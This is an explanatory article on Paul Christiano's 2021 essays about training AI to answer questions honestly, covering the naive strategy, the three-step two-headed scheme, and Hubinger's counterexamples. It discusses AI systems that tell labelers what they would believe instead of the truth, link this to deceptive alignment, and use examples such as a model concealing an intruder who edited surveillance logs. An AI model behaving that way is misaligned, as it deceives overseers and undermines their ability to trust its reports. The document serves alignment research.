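# Paul Christiano's 2021 essays on training AI to answer questions honestly

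## Why a model trained on human answers may learn to imitate people

In mid-2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published four connected essays on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of how to make AI systems safe. All four are about training an AI system to tell people what it knows, including on questions where people have no way to check the answer. Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano for a podcast that December and introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano uses "alignment" to mean that an AI system is trying to do what people want it to do.

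Christiano's first essay, on teaching machine-learning systems to answer questions honestly, already proposed a three-step training scheme as a remedy. He then noticed that he had never clearly described the method he was trying to fix, so he described it in a second essay, calling it a naive alignment strategy. The third, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, covered a similar failure that arises when the AI system and its users use different concepts. The fourth proposed experiments to test whether honesty carries over to new kinds of questions. These essays are working notes, and Christiano thought almost all the specifics in the first were unlikely to hold up over the long term. By the end of the year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had restated the whole problem in a longer report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

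### The naive training strategy

Suppose someone trains an AI system both to make money and to answer its owner's questions about the world. The owner might want to know why Alice just wired $1,000 into the account, or what Bob is thinking. To produce training data, the owner picks questions that people can answer reliably, collects their answers, and trains the system to give the same ones. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy. The owner hopes the system will also honestly answer the questions that nobody could answer reliably, which were left out of the training data.

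If an AI system uses some knowledge to do its task well, Christiano wants it to use that knowledge to answer questions well too. For example, if the system bought a stock because it expects a merger announcement, the owner should be able to learn of the merger by asking. If it expects the announcement because it inferred that executives of the companies have been talking for a month, the owner should be able to learn of the talks too. This is different from asking the system to explain its decisions.

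A system that predicts events derives its predictions from an internal representation, which researchers call its world model. If the world model represents the merger talks and the system's trades depend on that representation, then the system "knows" about the talks in the fairly minimal sense Christiano needs.

The strategy could fail because of how training works. A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies examples together with the desired answers, and a loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the desired ones. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates a small change to each number that would lower the loss, makes all the changes at once, and repeats this many times. The loss depends only on the network's answers, not on how it produced them, so two networks that give the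 same answers on the training questions get the same loss, even if they arrive at those answers in completely different ways and would answer every other question differently.

### Two ways to get the training answers right

In Christiano's main example, the system receives video of the last few days and a question about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People with information about the later period write the answers, and the system trains on the resulting triples of video, question and answer.

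A model can score well by predicting what will happen and translating its own knowledge into natural language, which Christiano calls the intended policy. It can also score well with the instrumental policy, which predicts what will happen, including what the people who write the answers will see and believe, and then outputs whatever they would write. This policy gives good answers only because they get a low loss, so its answers can turn bad as soon as good answers no longer do.

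The two policies agree on the train question. Alice takes the train and the labelers (the people writing the answers) see that she does, so "yes" is both the true answer and the one they write down. Now suppose both systems' world models predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, so discreetly that no labeler would ever find out. A system with the intended policy reports the blackmail when the owner asks, or at least answers follow-up questions well enough for the owner to judge what is going on. A system with the instrumental policy predicts that a labeler would see nothing wrong, and answers that nothing is wrong. *AI alignment research links*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, says that answering as a human judge would is the same as answering truthfully for as long as people can understand everything that is going on.

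Scoring the system on something other than matching human answers would not be enough to solve the problem. A system can learn to produce whatever the loss function rewards, and this instrumental policy will generalize badly wherever people cannot tell a good question-answerer from a bad one. When the loss function rewards matching people, the instrumental policy is to predict what a person would say.

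The term "inaccessible information" comes from Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020), published a year before the essays. His first example is a model that is excellent at predicting what Alice will say next. Such a model may represent Alice's thoughts in detail, because they explain what she says, and still offer no way to ask what she is thinking. People can check a prediction about her words by waiting to hear what she says, but they can't check a claim about her thoughts that way. Christiano informally defines information as accessible if people can check it or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information happens to supply it too.

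He then compared two ways of extending the model so that it also talks about Alice's thoughts. The first adds machinery for describing the representation of her mind in words. The second replaces each question with, roughly, "which answer will make my trainer happiest?" and answers that instead, which is simple to specify. A weak model would do this badly because it would not understand its trainer well enough to guess which answers please, so honest description would have lower loss. Christiano expected this advantage to vanish by the time models reach human level. On his account, the problem therefore gets worse as models become more capable, and good behavior from a weak model is poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

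Christiano regards the instrumental policy as closely related to deceptive alignment, with a difference in emphasis. Deceptive alignment is the scenario in which a system has goals of its own and behaves well in training so that it can gain influence later. A system with the instrumental policy may have no further purpose, since telling people what they want to hear can simply be what it learned to do. That requires no long-term planning and no understanding of how training changes the system, so he expected simple forms of the instrumental policy to appear much earlier than deceptive alignment. He also liked that one can describe the instrumental policy without first defining "alignment" or "optimizer".

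### A dispute about the word "honest"

One commenter on the first essay doubted that the two policies differ in the way Christiano supposed. The intended policy is supposed to give "the real answer", but the commenter objected that the essay offered no way to tell real answers from fake ones. The commenter also doubted that real answers exist, as opposed to answers that are more or less useful for some purpose. The commenter argued that any "real" answer is ultimately a human one because people set up the whole arrangement, so the policies differ only in whether they imitate people directly or indirectly.

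Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but he thought he could do without one. Everyone agrees that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so saying what a person would say differs from answering honestly. If training strongly tends to produce that kind of imitation, he considered it a problem even when the alternative is unclear. His example was a system that reports that no one entered the datacenter, although its world model represents an intruder who got in, took control of the drives holding the surveillance logs, and edited them to remove every trace. He was willing to call such an answer wrong, and to look for a training algorithm that avoids it, if the answer plays a critical part in a story of how a catastrophe happens. He treated algorithms that can be run, and predictions of how they might lead to disaster, as fundamental. He thought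 other concepts could become clearer along the way, much as mathematicians who agree on what counts as a proof come to share intuitions about the rest.

The commenter replied with a milder version of the scene. An authorized employee walks into the datacenter, and when someone investigating a security breach asks about it, the system says that no one entered. That could be a reasonable answer in context, since "no one" plausibly means "no one unauthorized". The commenter granted that the distinction between the policies would catch flagrant cases, but argued that this kind of ambiguity is common throughout language, so the approach could not solve alignment on its own.

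That last claim is probably right, but Christiano had not said otherwise, and it does little to weaken the distinction. The investigator can clear up the employee case with one more question ("not even staff?"), and Christiano's description of the intended policy already allowed for this kind of conversation when a word like "blackmail" is vague. Follow-up questions don't help with the edited logs if each reply is again what a deceived person would say. Another participant suggested reading "honestly" as "appropriately to the best of your knowledge", which captures most of what the argument depends on.

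### Why training might favor imitation

If both policies fit the training answers, those answers don't determine which one the network learns. A common model is the simplicity prior, under which training tends to find solutions that take less information to specify. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each extra bit a solution needs halves its prior probability, so a solution that needs 20 more bits than another starts out about a million (2²⁰) times less likely. This is only an approximation, because gradient descent does not count bits, but it makes the argument precise enough to examine.

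Christiano's first reason for worry is that the instrumental policy, which imitates people, may be simpler than the intended policy, which answers honestly. Both need the same world model, which is by far the largest part of either. A system that makes money among people has to predict them, so its world model already covers how they see, reason and talk, and a good enough model covers the labelers too. The instrumental policy only has to point to the part of that model that represents what ends up in the training set. The intended policy needs rules for translating the internal representation into natural language. Writing out those rules more or less means writing out what words mean, which takes a great deal of information that can't be compressed. Much of that information is already in the model of human speakers, but the intended policy has to specify it again.

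Christiano presented this as an argument about what may happen, and he did not know whether there is a shorter way to specify the translation. The argument is also weaker for a system whose task involves no people, because that system would have to build a model of the labelers from scratch. In 2020 he had raised a point on the other side, that the instrumental policy looks wasteful to run. The system first works out what is true and then works out what to say given that, when it could have stopped after the first step. He saw no easy way to use this, because training that favored less computation over a shorter specification would give up a preference that makes machine learning work well.

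The second reason is that the training data contains mistakes, and it would hold even if honest translation were the simpler policy. A system that understands the labelers can predict some of their errors. On those examples, training penalizes an honest answer but not the instrumental policy, which reproduces the labeler's mistake. Random errors give imitation no such advantage, because nobody can predict them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an explanation for general readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that even a list of answers without any mistakes would give the system no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they believe.

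As an invented example, suppose the intended policy is 1,000 bits simpler than the instrumental policy, which gives it an overwhelming initial advantage. Suppose also that one label in 1,000 contains a predictable mistake, and that the intended policy gives each mistaken label a probability of 1 in 32, while the instrumental policy gives it a probability close to 1. Each mistake then reduces the intended policy's advantage by about 5 bits, because 2⁵ is 32. After 200 mistakes, or 200,000 labels, the advantage is gone, and further data favors imitation. The initial advantage is fixed but the penalty grows with the dataset, so the instrumental policy wins under indefinite data collection, as Christiano wrote, however good the initial bias was. A trainer therefore has to prevent the mistakes or keep them from affecting which policy the model learns.

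Wording makes the difficulty worse. A reader of the second essay pointed out that most questions can be answered correctly in many ways, and that a system has to pick the wording a person would have used, which takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. If the loss function rewards matching the text, a true answer in unexpected words scores worse than a prediction of what the labeler would write. Christiano agreed that this requires something clever, and referred to the part of his scheme in which the trainer penalizes an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another.

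### Optimists, skeptics and the simplest hard case

Christiano had by then spent seven years talking with machine-learning researchers about alignment. His impression, which was not based on a survey, was that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected someone to find a strategy that makes sufficiently smart models generalize in the intended way, reporting what they believe even on questions outside the training set. "Answer as well as you can" sounds like a simpler rule than "work out what the person grading you would say" to people, who already know how to put their thoughts into words. Christiano's first reason to expect imitation is that a network may have to learn this skill, and that learning it may be considerably difficult. Neither side had measured how difficult. His impression of the optimists explains why he chose this target. If so much of the field's confidence rests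 on good generalization, a case where good generalization looks hard to get is valuable to study.

Many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the entire project, and Christiano had some sympathy with them. He had traditionally avoided the naive strategy because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy. He still thought a solution would need something like iterated amplification, in which people answer harder questions with the help of AI systems and train further systems on the results. But he had come to doubt that such methods could fully avoid the naive strategy's problems. He suspected that they too would sometimes need a neural network to translate between a model's internal representations and human language, and that network could go wrong in the same ways.

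Christiano said he disagreed with the skeptics mainly about method. He wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem is hard before concluding that it is hard. The two reasons for imitation were not yet such a case, because he was fairly optimistic that some approach could deal with both. He planned to keep looking for failure scenarios that none of the approaches he knew could possibly prevent.

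## The three-step training scheme

Christiano's first essay addresses the two causes of imitation in order. Step 1 changes the learning process so that honest translation takes no more information to specify than imitation does. Step 2 adds training data that gives honesty an advantage, and Step 3 tries to stop labeling errors from cancelling that advantage. Christiano had no working code for the scheme and considered Step 1 the most uncertain part. By the time he wrote his next essay, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he did not think he had succeeded.

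Christiano also left out imitative generalization, a remedy he expected to matter eventually. In that approach, a network learns only a world model, and people use their sense of what is plausible to decide how to translate it into human concepts. In the three-step scheme, as is more usual, one network both learns the model and translates it.

### Step 1: making honesty as cheap as imitation

A neural network can use one computation for several outputs. A head is the part of the network that turns this shared computation into one of those outputs. Christiano's network has two heads that answer the same questions from the same world model. The honest head follows the intended policy, and the imitating head follows the instrumental policy.

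The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who worked on the scheme with Christiano, described the heads more exactly in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). In his setup, the world model supplies a set of basic statements, and the system deduces further statements from them. The honest head converts a question into the system's internal language, finds the answer among the deductions and converts it back. The imitating head treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what the system has deduced about how a person would respond to that string, so it never has to interpret the question itself.

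Learning happens in two stages. In the first, the learner sets both heads and part of the world model, but none of the facts about how people answer questions. Hubinger describes the result as a world model with "a human-sized hole". In the second, the learner fills the hole subject to a consistency condition, which requires the two heads to agree on a chosen set of questions. One can picture the learner sampling the first stage, then resampling the second until the heads agree.

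The requirement that the two heads agree determines much of the description of people. Suppose the honest head answers that Alice took the train. The heads agree only if the missing facts describe a labeler who, having seen her take it, writes "yes". If the questions are varied enough, almost every possible description of people makes the heads disagree on some question, and the ones that remain describe people who use language as the honest head does. Christiano wanted to specify language and derive much of the description of people from it, whereas an ordinary learner specifies people and derives language from them.

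Christiano uses example numbers to illustrate how this could offset the honest head's extra complexity. In his example, the world model takes N bits to specify, where N is about a trillion, the honest head takes 10,000 bits, and the imitating head takes 1,000. Under a plain simplicity prior, an honest system takes N + 10,000 bits and an imitating one takes N + 1,000, so the honest system is 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely.

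In the two-headed version, the first stage specifies half the world model and both heads, for N/2 + 11,000 bits. The other half of the world model would normally cost another N/2 bits, for a total of N + 11,000, which is worse than either single-headed system. The consistency condition makes the second half cheaper. Choosing one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, but if a condition rules out all but eight of them, the choice takes only three. In the same way, if only one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions of people makes the heads agree, the condition saves 10,000 bits:

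(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

That equals the cost of plain imitation.

One reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, taking the gap between 10,000 and 1,000 to reflect how much rarer truthful people are than untruthful ones in the world model. The total would then be N + 2,000, and imitation would still win. Christiano replied that the 1,000 bits measure how hard it is to look up what the person says, not whether the person is right, so the gap doesn't measure how rare truthful people are. He estimated that a randomly specified person would answer the questions correctly with probability 2^−10,000, the same as the fraction of all possible functions that do so.

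The reply is correct if, as Christiano explicitly assumed, a randomly chosen description of people is no more likely to produce correct language use than a randomly chosen translation rule. The assumption could fail. Christiano's deliberately silly example was a world model that simulates physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language evolve. Such creatures might use language correctly far more often than one time in 2^10,000, in which case requiring correct use would save fewer bits. He thought these cases would be harmless once he combined the scheme with iterated amplification, but he did not work that out in the essay.

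The saving is also limited, because the learner can always make the heads agree by building a second copy of the honest head, for example inside the world model. Agreement can therefore never save many more bits than that copy requires. At best, Step 1 recovers the bits used for the honest head and produces a tie.

Hubinger wondered whether an ordinary simplicity prior might already produce the tie, because an honest head could reuse the information about language in the model of people. He thought this very plausible, but gave two cases where the prior would not help. If the world model represents people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, including their mistakes, the simplest way to extract the meanings may be to copy the mistakes too, and the supposedly honest head would then behave like the imitating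 one.

### The second-simplest solution

One reader who had found the algorithm confusing later restated it without any machine learning. If two solutions pass every available test and the one you want is more complicated, sampling from a simplicity prior will almost always return the simpler one. The algorithm instead samples two solutions at once, together with some shared background that both depend on, and requires the two to behave alike.

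If both samples are the same solution, they behave alike whatever the background is, so the requirement rules out nothing. Two different solutions behave alike only against a few special backgrounds. Write a for the pair of solutions, b for the background and G for the requirement. The procedure first draws a, then redraws b until G holds, which gives each acceptable combination the probability

p(a, b) / p(G | a)

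where p(G | a) is the chance that a random background satisfies the requirement for that pair. Say that a mixed pair starts out 1,000 times less likely than a pair of identical simple solutions. If only one background in 1,000 makes the mixed pair agree, dividing by that chance multiplies the probability of the right background by 1,000, and the handicap is gone. In Christiano's case the pair is the two heads and the background is the description of people.

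The restatement also shows why the order of the draws matters. A learner that drew everything at once and discarded whatever failed the test would keep the surviving combinations in their original proportions, so the mixed pair would stay 1,000 times less likely. Redrawing only the background lets the mixed pair keep all of its original probability, concentrated on the few backgrounds that work. The learner therefore needs bits to state a condition but no extra bits to satisfy it. Hubinger pointed out that the first stage can impose any condition it can state in few bits, and he built several of his counterexamples on that fact.

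A short enough program could in principle exploit the same saving under a plain simplicity prior. It would contain the first stage and an instruction to find facts about people that make the heads agree, but it would have to repeat that enormous search for every question. Christiano preferred to search during training, where a better algorithm might make the search feasible.

### The version for neural networks

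One commenter asked what "spending bits" could mean for gradient descent, which moves through parameter space in small steps rather than drawing programs at random. Christiano answered by replacing description length with distance from the network's initial parameters, θ₀. He treated training as preferring solutions close to θ₀. A squared-distance penalty is equivalent, up to scaling and a constant, to a bell-shaped prior probability centered on θ₀, so moving further away corresponds to spending more bits.

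The two stages become two moves of the same parameters, from θ₀ to θ₁ and then from θ₁ to θ₂. Training looks for the θ₁ and θ₂ that maximize

L(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ′ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ′)) dθ′

Here L is the log probability that the first head gives to the training answers, so the first term rewards fitting the data. The two squared distances are the penalties for the two moves. C measures how much the heads disagree on average, and λ is a large number that heavily penalizes disagreement. λ has to be finite so that the objective is smooth enough for gradient descent.

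The last term serves the same purpose as the 10,000-bit saving. The integral covers every parameter setting θ′ that the second move could have reached, and gives more weight to settings that are close to θ₁ and whose heads agree. If few such settings exist, the integral is small and its logarithm is very negative, so subtracting that logarithm raises the score. A choice of θ₁ therefore scores well when agreement is unlikely near θ₁ but the second move still achieves it.

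This term also takes the most computation, because every change to θ₁ changes the integral, and a direct method would need a new round of optimization to estimate it each time. Christiano hoped to avoid this inner loop the way generative adversarial networks (GANs) do. In a GAN, one network produces fake images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Strictly, the trainer should find the best discriminator again after every change to the image-producing network, but the best discriminator changes slowly, so alternating small updates to the two networks is good enough. Christiano expected the best θ₂ to change slowly with θ₁ too. He suggested updating θ₂ by ordinary gradient descent, and at each step adjusting θ₁ so that the latest change in θ₂ reduces disagreement as much as possible. He was fairly optimistic about this part and planned a longer post on it.

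The squared distances cause a problem that does not appear in the bit counts. Moving one parameter by 2 in a single stage adds 4 to the penalty, but moving it by 1 in each stage adds only 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty is therefore lowest when half of every change is made in each stage, whereas in the argument for Step 1, the heads come from one stage and the facts about people from the other. Christiano acknowledged this in the comments, and did not particularly believe that this formulation would work. If absolute distances replace squared ones, the penalty is 2 either way, so splitting the change no longer has an advantage. Hubinger observed that neither penalty is a good model of which solutions are simple for real networks, so it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice.

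The heads can also reach agreement in an unwanted way. Gradient descent can reduce C by making the represented world simpler, so that every question has an easy answer and both heads get it right. To prevent this, Christiano proposed holding the honest head's answers fixed when calculating how to reduce disagreement, a technique called a stop-gradient. Training can then move the imitating head's answers toward the honest ones, but the calculation no longer favors making the honest answers easier to match. He thought the algorithm looked much more likely to work with this change. It also made him uneasy, because the formula no longer describes the training as a whole, and he saw no equivalent for the version that searches over programs. Hubinger later constructed one, though without a strong argument that it matches what the stop-gradient does in a real network.

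### Step 2: telling the heads apart

After Step 1, an honest system and one that imitates the labelers are about equally likely, and both fit the data. A natural way to break the tie is to add training examples that a naive labeler would get wrong. If the worry is that someone will blackmail the labelers, the trainers can include some cases of blackmail and label them very carefully. But the system can then learn to imitate the careful labeling, and nobody can add examples of mistakes that the careful process misses.

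Christiano's version uses two labeling processes. In simple labeling, a person who is part of the scene answers the question. In complex labeling, investigators collect camera footage, answers from many people and records from computer programs, then work out the best answer they can, possibly with the help of AI systems. They can also label scenarios that a model generates. A small dataset contains only questions that simple labeling gets right. A large dataset contains all of those, plus perhaps a tenth as many questions that simple labeling gets wrong and complex labeling corrects.

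The consistency condition applies on the small dataset, where the two heads have to agree. Only the first head has to give the right answers on the large dataset, and people will use its answers.

Each head could now turn out to be honest, to imitate simple labeling or to imitate complex labeling. Christiano kept 10,000 bits for honesty and 1,000 for imitating simple labeling, and assumed 2,000 for imitating complex labeling. That gives nine pairings:

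| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates simple labeling | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Imitates complex labeling | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Imitates complex labeling | Imitates simple labeling | at least 2,000 | assumed under 1,000 | over N + 1,000 |
| Imitates complex labeling | Imitates complex labeling | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
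| Imitates complex labeling | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates simple labeling | Any of the three | – | – | Does not fit the large dataset |

Two identical heads save no bits by agreeing, because they agree whatever people are like, but the learner has to specify them only once. Of the pairings that fit the data, the one that takes the fewest bits has an honest first head and a second head that imitates simple labeling. Most of the others take at least 1,000 bits more. The exception is the pairing of the two kinds of imitation, whose exact total depends on how surprising their agreement is.

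The result depends on several assumptions, which Christiano called somewhat heroic. The small dataset has to be rich enough to determine correct language use without help from the harder questions, or the condition will not save the full 10,000 bits. Agreement between the two kinds of imitation must also be fairly unsurprising. Christiano called this assumption dicey but found it plausible, because a careful investigation usually reaches the same answer as the person in the room, and knowing what counts as a mistake takes far less information than knowing a language. The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that imitating complex labeling still takes more bits than imitating simple labeling when an honest head is already available to build on.

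The scheme depends mainly on the assumption that complex labeling is harder to imitate than simple labeling. Christiano's best reason for this was that complex labeling uses AI assistants. A system cannot easily simulate another system as large as itself, so to predict a label that depends on such assistants, it would have to do something trickier, such as working out how several systems of its own size would respond to one another. Extra cameras and witnesses would matter much less, and he said in the comments that simple labeling might as well use them too. His largest worry was that predicting even simple labeling efficiently might need similar tricks, and then the 1,000-bit advantage could vanish.

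### Step 3: keeping errors out of the training signal

This arithmetic assumes that labelers never mark the honest answer wrong, because predictable mistakes would eventually cancel a 1,000-bit advantage. Christiano thought perfect labels were impossible, so he aimed for labels whose mistakes the model could not identify.

Suppose someone glances into a room, counts the chairs and misses one that is hidden from view. Investigators later study the video carefully, miss the same chair and confirm the wrong count. If the model doesn't represent the chair either, this wrong label does no harm, because an honest answer would contain the same mistake. The label does harm when the model represents both the chair and the reason people overlooked it, but such a model could help people find the mistake.

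The first remedy is to stop training on a single approved answer. Instead, the model produces two answers, and people record a preference only when they are confident that one is better. Training then penalizes an honest answer only if people confidently prefer a worse one. This also protects true answers that are worded unexpectedly. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Christiano said he wanted people to judge whether one answer is "much wronger" than another. He added that some ordinary training on text might still be necessary to keep the system competitive.

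He also suggested loosening the consistency condition, so that the honest head would only have to give answers that look plausible by the imitating head's standards. This probably makes Step 1 harder, because a looser condition rules out fewer descriptions of people and so saves fewer bits, while a tie with imitation requires saving all 10,000. A richer set of questions might make up the difference.

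A commenter on the same post doubted that comparisons people were confident about could teach enough. People can be sure how many chairs are in a room, but they are much less sure which of two replies to "How should I go about designing a chair?" is better. A good reply requires choosing among many true statements, and the choice depends on what the questioner values. Data restricted to clear cases might teach a system to translate facts without teaching it which facts to mention. Christiano thought that people could deal with usefulness separately once they could access the model's knowledge, for instance by having AI systems debate which reply is better and using the honest head to settle factual points. Hubinger was more willing to rely on generalization. He thought that if training on narrow questions produced an honest head, people could then ask it open-ended questions.

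The second remedy uses the model to explain people's mistakes. If it can answer enough related questions, people can ask it about the hidden chair and why they missed it. The explanation has to be plausible enough that they stop being confident in their original judgment and drop the comparison, but they don't need to be able to prove it.

A model could also learn to invent such explanations. Training would not penalize convincing inventions, but Christiano noted that it would not reward them either. He relied on Steps 1 and 2 to make an honest model more likely than one that invents explanations. The scheme is somewhat circular, because Steps 1 and 2 assume data that agrees with honest answers, and Step 3 relies on those steps to help produce that data.

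Deliberate deception is easier to guard against, at least during training, because trainers can avoid collecting data in situations where a capable adversary is trying to mislead them. For the system to work on a given day, only the data collected before that day has to be sound, so the precaution does not depend on the system preventing future manipulation.

For the remaining errors, Christiano mentioned methods that combine unreliable judgments into a more reliable one, or that make it harder for an attacker to find inputs that cause mistakes. He described these as hopes more than algorithms. He was still relatively optimistic, because learning from partly wrong data is closer to a traditional AI problem than the rest of the scheme. One reader pointed him to existing research on disagreement between labelers and on systems that ask for more examples when uncertain. But comparing labelers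 would not catch the hidden chair if they all watched the same video and missed it.

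## Where the scheme fails

Step 1 relies on an honest system saving bits when the two heads have to agree, but an imitating system can also save bits from this requirement. Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* works through several ways this can happen. He used a game in which a defender proposes a prior and an attacker looks for an unwanted system that does at least as well under it.

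### How an imitating system can use the agreement requirement

Hubinger rewrote the two heads in a form that makes the weakness easier to see. One head outputs the answer, the other outputs true or false, and the learner keeps only the world models for which the second head outputs true. This is equivalent to the original because a system can express any check as agreement, by having its two heads give the same answer when the check passes and different answers when it fails. Agreement between honest and imitating answers is therefore only one of many possible checks.

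Alternatively, the imitating system can leave its whole world model to the second stage and require that the statements deduced from it be logically consistent. A world model in which Alice is both at home and on the train at six o'clock would fail this check. The check is short and rules out a great many candidates.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect. In Christiano's example, plain imitation and the honest two-headed system both cost N + 1,000 bits. Suppose the consistency check takes 200 bits to state and saves 3,000. The imitating system then costs

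N + 1,000 + 200 − 3,000 = N − 1,800

The honest system can add the same check to its own. It pays N + 11,000 bits before any savings and gets 10,000 back from agreement between the heads. If the consistency check saves a further 3,000, the two systems tie:

N + 11,000 + 200 − 10,000 − 3,000 = N − 1,800

But the savings may overlap. A consistent world model may already have to contain people who use words coherently, which is part of what agreement between the heads would have determined. If 2,000 bits overlap, the honest system saves them only once, so its total saving is 11,000:

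N + 11,000 + 200 − 11,000 = N + 200

Imitation is now 2,000 bits cheaper. Hubinger calls this the composition problem, and he did not know how large the overlap would be.

The honest head is at a disadvantage here because the learner has to specify it in the first stage, before the consistency check has ruled anything out. Hubinger suggested several rounds of conditioning, so that the learner settles on a consistent world model before it specifies the honest head. In the invented example, the honest head could then reuse the 2,000 overlapping bits and would take 8,000 bits instead of 10,000, which restores the tie. He had not fully worked out this procedure, and he warned that it could be extremely difficult to implement in machine learning.

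### Checking every possible input

A more damaging check uses the training data. Suppose each input is a video whose second half is predictable from its first. The imitating system can require its world model to make that prediction correctly for every training video. This requirement is short to state, but a world model that meets it has to contain most of what there is to know about the world, probably including how people talk. Once the world model contains natural language, agreement between the heads saves the honest system almost nothing. Hubinger calls this dataset conditioning. It arises because the prior, which should rank systems before they see any data, applies its check to the data. He thought it was probably the most fatal problem for Christiano's version.

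Christiano's fix was to apply the check to every possible input. Most possible videos never occur in reality and have no predictable second half, so the imitating system would have to restrict its check to realistic ones. Recognizing those would probably require something close to a second copy of the world model, which would take far too many resources.

Simpler tests of what is real may exist, though. Some documents in the training data might carry a cryptographic signature, which a short program can verify. In practice, the trainer would need an adversary, a second network that searches for inputs on which the check fails. An adversary with access to the training data could present its signed documents but could not forge new ones, so the check would again amount to predicting real human writing. Hiding the data from the adversary prevents this, but Hubinger feared it would make the method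 essentially impossible to implement.

"Every possible input" also includes situations that people would misunderstand. One commenter asked whether a system whose heads agree everywhere could ever answer better than a human. Hubinger had avoided this problem by requiring agreement only on questions that people should be able to understand. Requiring it only on questions that people actually answer correctly would not work, because the heads always agree on those, so every world model would pass. He had no simple definition of "should understand", and the exemption allowed another failure, which he called "rocks for brains".

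If the world model describes people who understand nothing, there are no questions on which the heads have to agree, and the requirement holds automatically. Training would rule out this description, since such people could not have produced the training answers, but it still undermines the bit count. The requirement saves bits only to the extent that simple descriptions of people fail it, and this extremely simple one passes. With almost nothing saved, the honest system in Christiano's example needs about N + 11,000 bits, 10,000 more than plain imitation. Hubinger suggested defining the relevant questions without mentioning people, for example as questions about basic facts. He did not think a simple definition of "basic" would be that difficult to find, but he did not supply one.

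The learner can also save bits by describing people so that some event never happens, which means the heads never have to agree about it. Hubinger's example is a person who lives for a million years. The training data contains no such person, and predicting what one would do takes a lot of information. A world model in which nobody chooses to live that long fits the data and takes fewer bits. Christiano had introduced the stop-gradient to remove this kind of incentive, and Hubinger calculated that his own equivalent for program search gave the intended system a factor-of-two advantage. Ruling out some events could save enough bits to overcome that advantage. Hubinger suspected that repeating the procedure would make the factor as large as necessary, but he had not done the analysis.

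The original version appeared to fail because of dataset conditioning, and the replacement because of rocks for brains. The composition problem affects both. Of the open problems, Hubinger thought the definition of "should understand" was the most likely to turn out harmless. He remained optimistic about looking for unusual training procedures because researchers had explored so few.

### When the AI system and people use different concepts

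The argument for imitation so far assumes that the system already has a detailed model of people because its task requires one. Christiano's third essay describes a failure that does not depend on this assumption. An AI system may represent the world without concepts like "tree" or "cat", so it has to translate its knowledge into human concepts to answer questions about trees or cats. The simplest translation may be to work out what a camera would show and then infer, as a person would, what is there.

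Christiano wrote the human world model as W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible trajectories, each a complete sequence of events, such as a list of solid objects and how they move. P gives each trajectory a probability, so that cars are probably on the road and most objects obey Newton's laws. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation that each trajectory would produce. The AI's world model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), has its own trajectories and probabilities but shares the set of possible observations. A function called Answer takes a question and a set of beliefs about human trajectories, and returns a reply in natural language.

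A person who sees a video ω works out which trajectories could have produced it and answers from those:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The intended policy draws its conclusions in the AI's own world model, then uses a correspondence c, which maps each trajectory in S′ to one in S, to express them in human terms:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

For example, c might group small moving parts into the solid objects people recognize, or sort plants into the categories people use. A system can bypass c by using its own model to predict the video and then applying human inference to the result. The table lists the replies to "Is there a cat in the room?"

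| Situation in the AI's world model | Video | IntendedAnswer | HumanAnswer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is in the room and the camera works | Cat | Yes | Yes |
| The room is empty and the camera works | Empty room | No | No |
| The room is empty and a hacked camera shows a cat | Cat | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only working cameras, both policies fit it perfectly. In the last row, the human model can represent a hacked camera, but a person who sees only the video will consider a real cat far more likely.

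Christiano then asked whether the two-headed scheme would help. The honest system has to specify c. The imitating system has to specify the human model W instead, but it can save bits because W and W′ describe the same world and should therefore predict similar observations. Both systems can use an agreement requirement to fill in the rest of the description of people, so that saving no longer gives the honest system an advantage. The result depends on whether c takes more bits to specify than W.

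Specifying the correspondence c plausibly takes more bits than it saves. Once the AI's model and c are fixed, they largely determine the human model, W, so choosing c is a roundabout way of choosing W. But people may have arrived at W by looking for a simple model that predicts what they see. In that case a simplicity prior is close to the best possible way to specify W, and there is no particular reason why choosing a correspondence at random would do as well. To use invented numbers, if c takes 6,000 bits and W takes 4,000, the honest system needs 2,000 more bits than the dishonest one. Christiano called the argument shaky and wanted to test it on specific examples. He also did not believe that human thought really works this way, but he thought a training method should not fail if it did.

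### Missing concepts and corrupted observations

Even a perfect correspondence c loses information. If the AI models bacteria and people have no such concept, c discards the bacteria, and Alice's illness looks like bad luck. Christiano's more worrying example involves tiny machines that people have no concept of. The translation into human terms may show people in control when computers built from these machines are actually steering the future. IntendedAnswer would then be honest but still leave people badly misinformed.

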